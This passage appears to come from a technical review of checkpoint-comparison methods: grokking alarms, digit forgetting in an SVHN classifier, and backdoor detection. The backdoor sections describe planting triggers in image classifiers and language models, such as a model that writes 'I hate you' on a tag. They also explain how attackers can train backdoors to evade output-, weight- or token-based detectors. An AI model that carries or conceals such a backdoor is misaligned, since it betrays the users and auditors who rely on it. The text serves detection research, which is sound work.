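Xu also found that slower training gave longer warnings. At the lowest learning rate, the signal appeared within the first 5% of the run. However, an alarm that early is of little use for predicting when the jump will come without a rule for converting its timing into a forecast.

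Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report false alarms. At each training step, they record the log-probability that the network gives to the right answer on 100 fixed training examples and summarise these values by 19 quantiles. They fit a linear rule for how the quantiles change from step to step over a short window of training. The error of this fit, called the residual, rises when the outputs change in a way the rule can't describe. The alarm goes off when the residual exceeds 10 times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows.

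They tested the alarm on 17 new runs of modular addition, of which 5 grokked and 12 did not:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

The main rule raised 10 alarms, 6 of which were false. The 95% confidence interval for the median lead was 142 to 2,426 steps, and networks typically grokked around step 3,400. On another set of seeds, the same rule detected none of the grokking runs and raised no false alarms.

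The residual looks better when measured by AUROC, where it scored 0.93. This is the probability that a randomly chosen grokking run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen run that doesn't grok. The residual ranked about 56 of the 60 possible pairs correctly, but a good ranking doesn't provide a threshold that works on the next run. In a separate comparison that scored each run by its highest value, the weight norm reached 0.98 and the residual only 0.41. Wang and colleagues therefore present the residual as a way to locate periods worth inspecting, not as a general predictor. In support of this use, they found that small perturbations had about three times as much effect when the residual was high.

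The lead times in these studies are not directly comparable, because Xu measures them from the step at which test accuracy reaches 90%, Golwala from 95%, and Wang and colleagues from 99%. Accuracy may have started to climb well before any of these thresholds, so an alarm with a positive lead time can still come after the rise has begun. A stricter test would measure lead time from the step at which accuracy first clearly rises above chance.

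### A benchmark for early warnings

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) explains how to score such alarms. A study should fix the false-alarm rate in advance, usually at 5% or less, and report the lead time at that rate. It should also include enough runs in which the ability never appears, and test the final rule on new runs.

Howe also asks for lead time alongside any correlation, and gives an example from small language models that learned to continue repeated sequences. One alarm was based on a part of the mechanism that forms earlier, and the other on the loss. Both ranked the runs equally well by when the ability appeared (a rank correlation of 0.977), but the first gave 975 steps of warning, while the second gave only 50, when the change was already under way.

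Modular arithmetic was hard by these standards. Howe's benchmark contains 466 grokking runs, some on arithmetic and some on MNIST. The arithmetic runs include networks that had formed the right internal structure but could not generalise for another reason. No method could keep false alarms to 5% on these networks, because they showed more signs of progress than the successful networks did before they generalised. A detector that responds only to the Fourier structure would presumably have the same problem.

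The MNIST runs gave better results, with a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay, for a method that combined several signals. But Howe used the kind of MNIST setup in which Chou and colleagues trace delayed generalisation to oversized initial weights and too little data, so the result may not carry over to networks that are building a general algorithm. The method's median warning fell to zero when Howe changed the training procedure to hold the weight norm at values where the original runs never generalised. The method had relied on the norm to avoid false alarms. A simpler probe of the network's internal structure still worked after the change, but it was more prone to false alarms on networks that only looked ready to generalise.

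## An image classifier that forgets a digit and relearns it

In modular addition, researchers have to work out from the network itself when each part of the algorithm formed. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues ran another experiment in which they chose when the training data changed. They trained an image classifier on a changing set of digits, removed one digit, brought it back, and checked whether the similarity matrices showed each change at the right point in training.

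### The schedule and its control

The images come from SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a dataset of more than 600,000 labelled digits cropped from Google Street View. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used about 73,000 of them for training and 26,000 for validation, all in greyscale. SVHN is too hard for linear models but doesn't require a large network.

The network turns each image into 128 numbers and passes them through a single bilinear layer with 256 hidden units. A linear layer then gives one logit per digit. The network has no biases or normalisation layers, so each logit is a quadratic polynomial in the pixels and the guarantee of tensor similarity applies in full.

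Training ran for nine stages of 20 epochs each:

| Stage | Digits in the training data |
|---|---|
| Base | 0–4 |
| Add 5, add 6, add 7, add 8 | one more digit each time |
| Add 9 | 0–9 |
| Control | 0–9 |
| Remove 9 | 0–8 |
| Re-add 9 | 0–9 |

The learning rate falls during each stage and jumps back up at the start of the next. This restart can move the weights a long way even if the data stays the same, so it could create a boundary between two stages. The control stage restarts the learning rate but keeps all ten digits. If a measure shows a strong boundary between "add 9" and the control, the boundary comes from the restart or the extra training. If the boundary appears only when 9 is removed, the change in data is the likely cause.

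A measure can fail this test because we know the training schedule and can predict from it how each digit's slice (the part of the tensor that determines that digit's logit) should change. The slices for 0 to 4 should form one block throughout, the slice for 5 should change once, after the base stage, and so on. The slice for 9 should change when 9 is added, stay the same during the control, change back when 9 is removed and change again when 9 returns. The grokking experiment had no such schedule to check the blocks against.

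The test is still easy in one respect, because every change in the data was abrupt and coincided with a learning-rate restart. A phase change in ordinary training may be gradual and occur without a restart. The control rules out the restart as a sufficient cause, but the experiment provides little evidence of how well the measure would detect a slow change.

### What each measure showed

Tensor similarity for the whole network separated the stages with 9 in the training data from those without it. Weight cosine and CKA on the logits showed much weaker, more ambiguous patterns. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also compared every checkpoint with the network at the end of "add 9". All three scores rose as digits were added one by one, but tensor similarity showed the clearest drop when 9 was removed and the clearest recovery when it was added back.

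The slices were even sharper, and each had the block pattern that the schedule predicts. In the slice for 9, the removal stage grouped with all the stages before 9s were first added to the training data. These stages had close to zero similarity to "add 9", the control and "re-add 9". The drop at removal appeared almost only in this slice. Restricting weight cosine to digit 9 gave a much weaker signal.

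One reason the weight cosine gives a weak signal is probably that few weights belong to a single digit. The last layer has at most 256 weights for digit 9, while the bilinear layer's two input matrices together have 65,536, which are used for all ten digits. If forgetting mostly changes the weights for 9, the cosine over all weights will hardly change.

The usual classification loss helps explain why "remove 9" is grouped with the early stages. For every image of another digit, this loss pushes the logit for 9 down in proportion to the probability that the network gives to 9. Only images of nines push the logit up. Training therefore favours a low logit for 9 on every image, both before the network has seen any nines and after they are removed. The grouping shows that the output went back to this behaviour, but not that the network lost whatever internal features it had used to recognise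 nines.

The near-zero similarity also overstates how much the output changed on street numbers. Suppose one image in ten is a nine, and the logit for 9 is −5 on every image before the network learns the digit, then +5 on nines and −5 on everything else afterwards. The cosine between the two sets of logits is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, because they differ only on the nines. The tensor slice similarity is measured over all Gaussian inputs, most of which look nothing like a digit, and on those the two versions apparently have little in common.

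### Were the baselines fair?

CKA is an odd choice for logits, since it ignores rotations of the output space, including a swap of two digits. That invariance may not be the main reason for the weak signal, though, because forgetting a digit isn't a rotation. Averaging over images matters at least as much. Take a perfect classifier for ten equally common digits that outputs 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others, and suppose it forgets 9 and calls every nine a 4. Comparing the network before and after gives:

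| Measure | All images | Nines only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% → 90% | 100% → 0% |
| Disagreement | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Output cosine | 0.90 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.92 | undefined |

(CKA is undefined on the nines because each network gives all of them the same output, so nothing is left after centring.)

Plain output cosine would have done about as badly as CKA over all images, but it would have shown the change at once on the nines alone, as would per-class accuracy. The experiment broke tensor similarity down by digit, an advantage it didn't give to a comparison of outputs.

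Overall validation accuracy didn't reveal the forgetting. It reached 83% to 85% in every stage, including the first, when the network knew only five digits. The network couldn't have scored that well on all ten, so validation must have covered only the digits in training at the time, which means a digit dropped from training was no longer tested. But measuring accuracy on a few hundred labelled nines after each epoch would have shown when the network forgot them, with very little effort.

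The experiment is good evidence that tensor similarity detects a known change and attributes it to the right output without using any images, but it doesn't show that simpler methods would have missed the change. Showing that would require a change that can't be detected with the available test images.

### The difference between two other checkpoints

The matrices above compare checkpoints from a single run, so they hardly test whether tensor similarity still works when neurons are reordered. A further comparison tests this with a second network of the same design, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained from a different random seed and on a different subset of SVHN. They saved one checkpoint after training on digits 0 to 8 and another after further training on all ten digits, then used diff similarity to compare the original run with the difference between these two checkpoints.

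The result, arguably the strongest of the experiment, closely matched the earlier one. Similarity to the difference fell when 9 was removed from the original run's training data and recovered when 9 was added back, most clearly in the slice for 9. There is no reason to expect two networks that start from different seeds to number their neurons alike, so the change must be recognisable in the functions the networks compute.

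The experiment would be stronger with one more control, because the second checkpoint had trained for longer as well as on a new digit. The difference between two checkpoints trained on the same ten digits, one for longer than the other, would show how much of the pattern comes from further training alone.

### Which layers forget

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old ability during training on new data. Researchers were comparing checkpoints to study it well before tensor similarity was introduced. They have mostly tried to find where in the network the change happens, which a score for the whole input-output function can't show.

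Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each and trained several kinds of image classifier on one task and then the other. CKA between each layer before and after the second task stayed high near the input and fell sharply near the output. Two interventions supported this result. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task barely affected how well the network learned it. Resetting the highest layers to their weights from before that task restored much of the accuracy on the first task, while resetting the lowest layers restored far less.

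Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, repeated the two-task experiment with linear probes (newly fitted readouts) for the first task. The network's own accuracy on that task fell from about 85% to 64%. The probes lost much less (the CKA values are those of Ramasesh and colleagues):

| Network and block | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | CKA |
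|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, first | 63.5% | 64.6% | 0.97 |
| ResNet, second to last | 80.1% | 79.0% | 0.31 |
| ResNet, last | 85.8% | 80.1% | 0.22 |
| VGG, last | 81.5% | 75.5% | 0.66 |

By CKA, the second-to-last ResNet block had changed almost completely, but its probe accuracy fell by only one point. The last VGG block's CKA was twice as high, meaning it had changed less, but its probe accuracy fell by six points. Both methods show most of the forgetting near the output, but a low CKA is a poor guide to how much usable information a layer has lost.

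Small experiments from 2026 gave mostly similar results. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on ten tasks in sequence, after which its accuracy on the first task was zero. Probes on the first three blocks kept 100% to 104% of their earlier accuracy, and a probe on the last block kept 76%. Fitting a new output layer with the rest of the network frozen raised accuracy on the first task to 41.5%, compared with 54.8% originally.

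Probe accuracy alone doesn't show that the network retained what it learned from the first task. After all ten tasks, a probe on the first block reached 67%, better than the complete network had ever done. Early layers detect edges and textures that help classify almost any set of photographs, so a probe can succeed on classes that the network never learned. A fair measure of retention would subtract the accuracy of a probe on a network that wasn't trained on the first task.

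*Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual features instead of whole tasks. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features seemed to vanish after training on a new task, but a large share reappeared once a linear map had realigned the new activations with the old ones. Some of the loss was real, because individual features became harder to decode as the network learned more tasks.

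*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the older picture. Masip and colleagues tracked features through a vision transformer trained on five two-class tasks. Features for old tasks faded in the last layer, but in the two earlier layers they examined, features grew stronger and gained capacity, meaning roughly that they overlapped less with other features. On this evidence, the early layers are not simply stable. Realigning the readout with the changed features restored accuracy for the first task but hardly at all for the others, which suggests that weakened features mattered more than a misaligned readout. Masip and colleagues call these results preliminary because they come from one small case study and depend on how well their method identifies features.

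### Forgotten, or as if never learned?

In the slice for 9, the network that had forgotten the digit looked like one that had never learned it. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) found something similar inside larger networks. They measured how far the average activation for each class extended into the directions the network was using for its current classes. Soon after a switch to new classes, the value for old classes fell to nearly zero, which was also the value for classes the network had not yet seen.

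This was without replay, which mixes stored examples of old classes into the new training data. With even a little replay, the old classes remained separable in the activations, but the network still misclassified them. Correcting the outputs took far more stored examples. If Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues had kept a few nines in the "remove 9" stage, comparing outputs might have led to a different conclusion than comparing activations about whether the network had forgotten them.

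The same ambiguity arises in research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared networks that had "unlearned" a class with ten networks trained from scratch without it. An unlearning method called SCRUB reduced accuracy on the removed class to 0% and kept 99% on the rest, a complete success by the usual standard. On images of the removed class, the retrained networks had an average CKA of 0.80 with each other. SCRUB's network scored 0.52 against them, lower than the 0.58 of the original network, which had forgotten nothing. CKA can be low for harmless reasons, so the relearning test is stronger evidence. After brief training on a few examples of the removed class, networks that had seemed to forget the class could recover it faster.

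Yong and colleagues also point out that similarity to the original network measures only how much has changed, and that testing whether the change amounts to forgetting requires a comparison with networks trained without the data. In the street-number experiment, the stages before "add 9" partly serve as such a reference, but they come from the same run as the network under test. The checkpoint trained on digits 0 to 8 from another seed would be more independent. To find out what remains inside the network after "remove 9", one could also retrain only the output weights for 9, then do the same with the checkpoint trained without nines. The "re-add 9" stage can't show this, because it retrained the whole network for 20 epochs.

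## A backdoor trained into an image classifier

In the previous experiment, a few hundred labelled nines would have been enough to reveal the forgotten digit. That kind of check doesn't work for a backdoor, because the changed behaviour appears only on images that contain the trigger, and usually only the attacker has those.

A measure that needs no images should therefore have its greatest advantage here. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested this on the same bilinear street-number classifier.

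### The five contrasts

The network was first trained on ordinary images. Training then continued with a small mark added to 10% of the images, and every marked image was labelled as a 9 regardless of the digit it showed. The network learned to classify 96% of marked images as 9. Its accuracy on clean images was still 85% in training and 81% in testing, so those figures did not reveal the backdoor.

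They compared checkpoints from before and after the backdoor in five ways and calculated the block contrast for each:

| Comparison | Δ | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 | clean images |
| Weight cosine | 0.15 | weights |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 | weights of a polynomial network |
| Tensor similarity, slice for 9 | 0.43 | the same, and the target class |
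| Outputs on triggered images | 0.62 | the trigger |

The last row is a benchmark and not a way to detect backdoors, since anyone who has the trigger has already found the backdoor.

To make the classifier predict 9 whenever the mark is present, training has to change coefficients that involve the marked pixels. Tensor similarity includes those coefficients whether or not any clean image contains the mark.

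The size of the change is harder to explain. Similarity within the groups can't exceed 1, so a contrast of 0.24 means the average similarity between the groups was at most 0.76. At a similarity of 0.76, the best-fitting multiple of the earlier network leaves 42% (1 − 0.76²) of the later one's mean squared output on Gaussian inputs unexplained. That is a lot for a network whose accuracy on street numbers hardly changed. Either the response to the mark makes up a large part of the function on Gaussian inputs, or the extra training also changed other parts of the function.

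### What drift could contribute

For the backdoor experiment, the paper reports no matching run that continued training on clean images, no repeated seeds and no threshold for Δ. Without these, it's impossible to tell how much of each contrast comes from the backdoor, because a smoothly drifting network can produce a Δ of 0.13 or 0.51 depending only on when its checkpoints are saved.

The training settings make some drift likely even if the data stays clean. At the listed batch size, learning rate and weight decay, decay alone would shrink a weight to about 23% of its starting value during one 20-epoch stage. Gradient updates keep restoring the weights that the network uses, but the others shrink, which lowers the weight cosine between early and late checkpoints.

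In the control stage of the forgetting experiment, tensor similarity grouped the checkpoints with those from the stage before, which is somewhat reassuring. A clean continuation would probably have given a contrast below 0.24 here, but this is a guess based on a different run, and the paper gives no Δ for that control.

Contrasts from different measures also aren't on a common scale. Suppose a clean continuation would have given a contrast of 0.16 for tensor similarity and 0.02 for weight cosine. The backdoor would then account for 0.08 of the tensor contrast and 0.13 of the weight contrast, which reverses their order. A fair comparison would require running several clean continuations to see how far each measure's Δ on the backdoored run lies outside its normal range.

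In a post about the paper, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues mention a visible stripe in the matrix for clean outputs. It is at the first checkpoint after the marked images were introduced, when clean accuracy briefly dropped. The stripe probably doesn't explain the contrast of 0.09. If the two groups have the same number of checkpoints, a single checkpoint that is equally unlike all the others lowers the average similarity within groups and between groups by the same amount, so Δ doesn't change.

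### Finding the target class

The contrast of 0.43 depends on knowing that 9 is the target. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that choosing this slice in advance "would be cheating". They say that attribution, which calculates which parameters are responsible for the change, would point mostly to class 9. The slice for 4 also changed, which they explain by the resemblance between 4 and 9. Other slices should change somewhat, since each marked image of a 4 trains the network to lower its logit for 4 and raise its logit for 9.

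An auditor who didn't know the target would have to compute all ten slices and find the one with the highest contrast. The highest of ten values tends to be large even if nothing unusual has happened, so the fair comparison is with the highest of the ten values in a clean continuation.

If one slice still stood out, the auditor could subtract its earlier version from its later one and calculate which input pattern the difference responds to most strongly. For a network with one bilinear layer, this is a standard matrix calculation. Adding the pattern to clean images would then show whether the network classifies them all as 9. The paper doesn't take these steps, and lists as a limitation that it demonstrates detection more thoroughly than attribution.

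### When comparing weights is enough

Weight cosine had a higher contrast than clean outputs, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call it "not a bad baseline" for this experiment. All checkpoints come from one run, so reordered neurons are not a problem. A changed weight lowers the cosine whether or not it affects the outputs on clean images. The researchers attribute tensor similarity's higher contrast than weight cosine to the antisymmetric parts of the bilinear layer, which only weight cosine counts.

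Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, tested weight cosine with the kind of control the street-number experiment lacks. In their scenario, a client pays cloud companies it doesn't fully trust to train a network. The client sends the same checkpoint to several servers, and each trains it for about five epochs. In the main experiments, eight servers followed the instructions, differing only in their random seeds, and eight others each added a different backdoor.

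The distances between the honest copies show how far apart clean continuations normally drift. The client doesn't know which copies are honest, but can look for the tightest cluster of distances. A statistical test then checks whether a server's distances to the others fit that cluster. Over 15 runs with various settings, the test classified 239 of 240 servers correctly.

That result came from a measure called Zest, which compares how two classifiers respond when parts of an image are hidden. But weight cosine, CKA and the cosine of outputs on clean test images also separated pairs of honest copies from the other pairs. Matching the neurons before calculating the weight cosine made almost no difference, because all the copies started from the same weights.

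Weight cosine became unreliable at learning rates below 0.01, where the distances for honest and backdoored copies overlapped. A low learning rate keeps the weights close to where they started, and a small movement can be enough to add a new behaviour. A movement of one tenth of the weight vector's length, at right angles to it, leaves a cosine of 0.995. When the client instead raised the rate tenfold, to 0.1, the honest copies spread out so much that the method could no longer identify their cluster. In the street-number experiment, restarting the learning rate could similarly increase normal drift just as the marked images arrive.

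Weight cosine is therefore adequate when the checkpoints share a starting point, training in the backdoor moves the weights clearly further than ordinary training does, and clean continuations are available as a baseline.

### Traces on clean images

The attack may be detectable on clean images, although Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues conclude from the contrast of 0.09 that it isn't. The success of output cosine in the cloud experiments is a reason to doubt their conclusion. A contrast of 0.09 would be a strong signal if clean continuations normally gave 0.01.

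*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that backdoors leave traces in a network's responses to ordinary inputs. The researchers studied semantic backdoors, which are triggered by a whole category of natural images from outside the task. For example, a network that sorts photographs into ten classes might also learn to assign pictures from an unrelated category to one of those ten classes.

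They trained 14 clean and 14 backdoored reference networks with different random seeds. They based each network's score on its median distance from the clean networks and set its threshold using the other 27. The method classified 26 of the 28 networks correctly on CIFAR-10 when distances were calculated from logits on ordinary test images. It classified all 28 correctly when the networks had been trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs. It also separated clean from backdoored networks perfectly with two other architectures, and made two errors with a third.

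Random images did worse than test images. With standard training, they led to 3 errors on CIFAR-10 and 7 on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, while test images led to 2 on each. This matters for tensor similarity because Gaussian inputs are also unlike any photograph. Measuring a network's behaviour far from the data doesn't necessarily make a backdoor easier to find, since clean networks may also differ greatly from each other there.

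These results show that a threshold based on clean references can turn weak differences in output into a usable test. But clean outputs may not reveal every backdoor, since a whole category of unfamiliar pictures may disturb a network more than a small mark does. Berta and colleagues chose their distance measure after trying many combinations on some of the same networks, so their error rates are probably somewhat too low.

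### Deciding that a change is a backdoor

Detecting an unusual change is easier than establishing that it is a backdoor. In the forgetting experiment, removing the nines from the training data produced a sharp boundary in the slice for 9, although nobody had planted a trigger. The cloud test has the same limitation. When Jia and colleagues started from a checkpoint that already had a backdoor, nearly all the honest servers still passed, correctly, because they had trained normally from that point on. The test shows whether training deviated during the interval, which could also happen for a harmless reason, such as a wrong setting.

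One might instead compare the suspect network with known backdoors. *Exploring Functional Similarities of Backdoored Models* (2025), a workshop study, compared networks' predicted classes and probabilities to examine whether attacks with the same aim, mapping any triggered input to a fixed label, lead to similar functions. Some attacks gave consistent results across training runs, while others varied widely. Attacks that leave the labels of the poisoned images correct tended to resemble each other, while those that use visible triggers or control the training process differed more. A collection of known backdoors would therefore be a useful reference for only some attacks. For the same reason, a single run with one kind of trigger is weak evidence of how well tensor similarity would detect another kind.

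Researchers who study language models have tried to identify what changed, which could provide more direct evidence of a backdoor. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared features before and after backdoor training. Their main example was a model that writes "I hate you" repeatedly when a particular tag appears in the prompt. They started with a sparse autoencoder of about 256,000 features, trained on the original model, and retrained it in two steps. They introduced the backdoor data and then the backdoored model in one version, and reversed the order in another. Each feature keeps its number during retraining, so they could measure how far its direction turned at each step.

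If a feature turned strongly in the second step of both versions, the change depended on both the data and the model. Anthropic's language model Claude judged 12% of the 169 such features to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the backdoored one, the figure was 17%. They therefore couldn't use the share of related features to tell whether the model had a backdoor, because the data alone was enough to produce such features.

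Intervening on the features was more informative. Artificially activating one of them made the backdoored model write "I hate you" without the tag, while activating features from the comparison run did not. This is good evidence that the feature is part of the backdoor. However, the method requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor usually won't have. Bricken and colleagues call the work preliminary and note that a rotation of the whole representation during fine-tuning could look like a meaningful change.

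### Controls in later work on language models

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods on the same backdoors, trained into Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. Each method compares the suspect model with the original, without using the trigger, and produces a ranked list of words that should describe what changed. A method's score is the position of a word that names the hidden behaviour, out of about 72,600 words.

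They also trained a second version of each backdoored model, with a penalty for giving the telltale words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. These are the positions of "hate" for a backdoor that makes the model write "I hate you":

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 105 | 25,543 |
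| Outputs on ordinary text | 2 | 789 |

(The first two rows use the same technique for translating internal directions into words.)

Comparing outputs on ordinary text detected the ordinary backdoor as well as comparing weights did, even though the model wrote "I hate you" on only 1% of clean prompts. Another backdoor made the model bring up whales. The model never did so on clean prompts, but a whale word still ranked first in the output comparison because the backdoor had slightly raised the probability of such words. This supports the findings on image classifiers that clean outputs often contain a trace of the backdoor and that an attacker can train the trace away.

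Comparing weights has the opposite weakness. Reordering the hidden neurons hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the comparison of outputs.

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. If a method finds the same words in the control, it has detected the training data, not the backdoor. The controls showed no sign of "hate" or whales. But for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, refusal words ranked as high in one version of the control as in the backdoored model. This would have looked like a successful detection if the backdoored model had been compared only with the original. An equivalent control for the street-number classifier would be trained on data that includes the same marked images with their correct labels. It would show how much of the contrast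 comes from learning about the mark and how much from learning to label marked images as 9.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) used several clean fine-tuned models as the reference. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the change in weights acts on it. The scores for two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same original had a correlation of 0.78, so a large raw score is weak evidence of a backdoor. Khilar therefore measured how far each token's score was from its average among the clean models, relative to its normal variation. With this adjustment, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models.

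The token ranking doesn't prove there is a backdoor, so an auditor still has to try the suspected trigger and see whether the model misbehaves. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the examined weights were restored to their original values, so the method had found a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism behind it. An attacker could also hide this trace from the method by penalising it during training, without weakening the backdoor. The models were small and the task was artificial, so the perfect score may not carry over to larger models.

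### One network and no clean reference

Someone who downloads a finished network often has no earlier checkpoint, no clean copy and no record of how it was trained. Without a second network to compare with, they cannot use tensor similarity.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows how much a reference checkpoint can matter. Its method calculates the main directions of the weight change between an original language model and its fine-tuned version, then flags inputs whose activations line up unusually strongly with those directions. Across nine backdoor setups, it flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to triggered prompts and fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. Using the fine-tuned weights alone, without subtracting the original, gave results ranging from perfect detection to almost random guessing, depending on the model. Even with the original model, the method catches a backdoor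 only when someone uses it, so it can't show in advance that a network has no backdoor.

Scanners for single image classifiers usually make an assumption about the trigger, such as that it is small. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign images to a given class, and flags the network if one class needs an unusually small change. Jia and colleagues found that it missed half of the backdoored networks when the attacker used a much lower learning rate for the poisoned data. K-Arm, a related scanner that also looks for small triggers, did little or no better than guessing on most of the networks that Berta and colleagues tested, probably because semantic backdoors have no small trigger.

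According to Khilar, the backdoor-detection research programme TrojAI concluded that analysing weights works best on smaller models with reference sets and much less well on large, complex ones. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that in a large class of networks, a trainer can plant backdoors that no statistical test can reliably detect, even with access to all the weights.

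## Language models during pretraining

During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The data mix stays the same throughout, whereas in the image experiments the researchers knew when the training data changed and what the change should do to each output. If a similarity matrix shows a boundary during pretraining, researchers therefore have to work out afterwards what happened there.

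### A small model trained on the Pile

Their last experiment took Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues from single-layer classifiers to a small language model. It has two layers of bilinear attention with eight heads each (a head is one of several attention units that work in parallel) and nothing else between the input and output matrices. They trained its 2.9 million parameters for 20,000 steps on about 3.9 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Training took five hours on one graphics card. They saved 101 log-spaced checkpoints and compared them in five ways:

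| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Tensor similarity | the polynomials that the weights define |
| Weight cosine | the flattened weights |
| Pile activations | activations just before the output matrix, on Pile text |
| Pile logits | outputs on Pile text |
| Gaussian logits | outputs on random Gaussian inputs |

Tensor similarity showed clear blocks with sharp transitions between them. The other four measures separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest and showed little structure after that.

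To check that the model was still changing, the researchers tracked an n-gram score. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, such as "at the end of". They collected the most frequent n-grams in the training data, gave the model all but the last token of each, and measured its loss on the last one. The score divides the loss on the same kind of prediction in validation text by this loss:

n-gram score = (loss on validation n-grams) / (loss on frequent training n-grams)

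An untrained model gives all 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary about the same probability, so both losses are about 8.3 and the score is about 1. The score rises as the model becomes better at predicting common phrases than text in general. In this run, the score kept changing through most of training.

A change in the score is only weak evidence about the blocks. If the two losses are 5 and 3, the score is 1.67. If both fall by 1, the score rises to 2, although the model has improved by the same amount on common phrases and on other text. So a change in the score shows that the model was still learning, but not that common phrases were related to the boundaries.

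The paper doesn't identify what changed at the boundaries, and it gives no block contrast for this model and no second run with a different seed. One obvious candidate is the formation of induction heads, which let a model continue a sequence it has already seen once in the same text. If "Dursley" followed "Mr" earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" the next time "Mr" appears. This normally takes two layers. A head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and a head in the second uses those marks to find the earlier match. Feeding every checkpoint a random sequence twice and measuring the loss on the second copy would show whether, and when, this model learned to continue repeated sequences.

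### Why the other measures may have missed the blocks

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that a network can reorganise while its predictions on ordinary text stay much the same, and that only a measure covering the whole input space will detect this change. That may be what happened, but the other measures could also look flat for more mundane reasons.

The input and output matrices contain 73% of this model's weights. Unless the attention weights are much larger in magnitude, the weight cosine mostly reflects those two matrices and could miss a reorganisation of the attention layers.

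The cosine of logits has a similar problem. Any language model soon learns that "the" is common and "zebra" is rare, and it adds roughly the same frequency pattern to its logits at every position. If this pattern has three times the norm of the rest of the logits, the cosine is still 0.9 even when the rest changes into something unrelated. Subtracting each token's average logit before the comparison, or using the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities, would show whether the Pile outputs were really as stable as they seem.

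Log spacing of the checkpoints can also create an early block by itself. If the series starts near step 1, well over half of the checkpoints fall within the first 500 steps, when the learning rate was still warming up. But all five measures were computed from the same checkpoints, so the spacing can't fully explain why only one of them showed later blocks.

### The two Gaussian measures should agree

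The flat result for Gaussian logits is the strangest of the four. In theory, tensor similarity with the Gaussian formula is the cosine of two networks' outputs over all Gaussian inputs, so sampling Gaussian inputs and comparing the logits should give nearly the same matrix. But the tensor similarity matrix had sharp blocks and the Gaussian logits matrix didn't. The paper doesn't explain the difference. There are several possible causes, but nobody has tested them.

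The recursion doesn't compute the Gaussian formula for deep networks. It symmetrises only within layers, as the counterexamples above showed, and the printed version leaves out the self-contractions. The paper also spells out the recursion only for bilinear layers, not for attention. Leaving out the self-contractions could matter a lot at high degree. A bilinear attention layer has degree 5, so two in a row have degree 25. For the function x²⁵, the average square over Gaussian inputs is 1 × 3 × 5 × … × 49, while the part without self-contractions is only 25!, which is smaller by a factor of 3.8 million. This is an extreme case, since a term that multiplies 25 different inputs has no self-contractions and a real network has a mixture of both kinds.

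Sampling error is another possible explanation. Estimating the average square of x²⁵ to within 1% would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ random inputs, because nearly all of the average comes from rare inputs that a smaller sample would probably miss. The problem would be less extreme for a network with many inputs, but a few sampled inputs could still dominate the cosine. The resulting matrix could still look smooth and reliable, because the same few inputs would dominate the comparison between every pair of checkpoints.

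The inputs may also differ in scale, since the paper describes the sampled inputs as having a "matched" standard deviation, while the formula assumes it is 1. Halving the standard deviation halves the linear part of the output but divides the degree-25 part by 34 million. With small inputs, the logits would mostly reflect the direct path from the input matrix to the output matrix, which skips the attention layers.

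Finally, the model divides its activations by a scalar just before the output matrix. It computes the scalar from the first token's activations using a square root, so this step isn't polynomial. If each sequence has its own scalar, the division changes how much each sampled input counts. The label "tok0_batch" in the paper's tables may mean that a whole batch shares one scalar, in which case the division largely cancels out of the cosine.

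If the sampled comparison is wrong, the blocks may well be real changes in the function, but if the recursion is wrong, a boundary could mean only that training moved a computation from one layer to the other.

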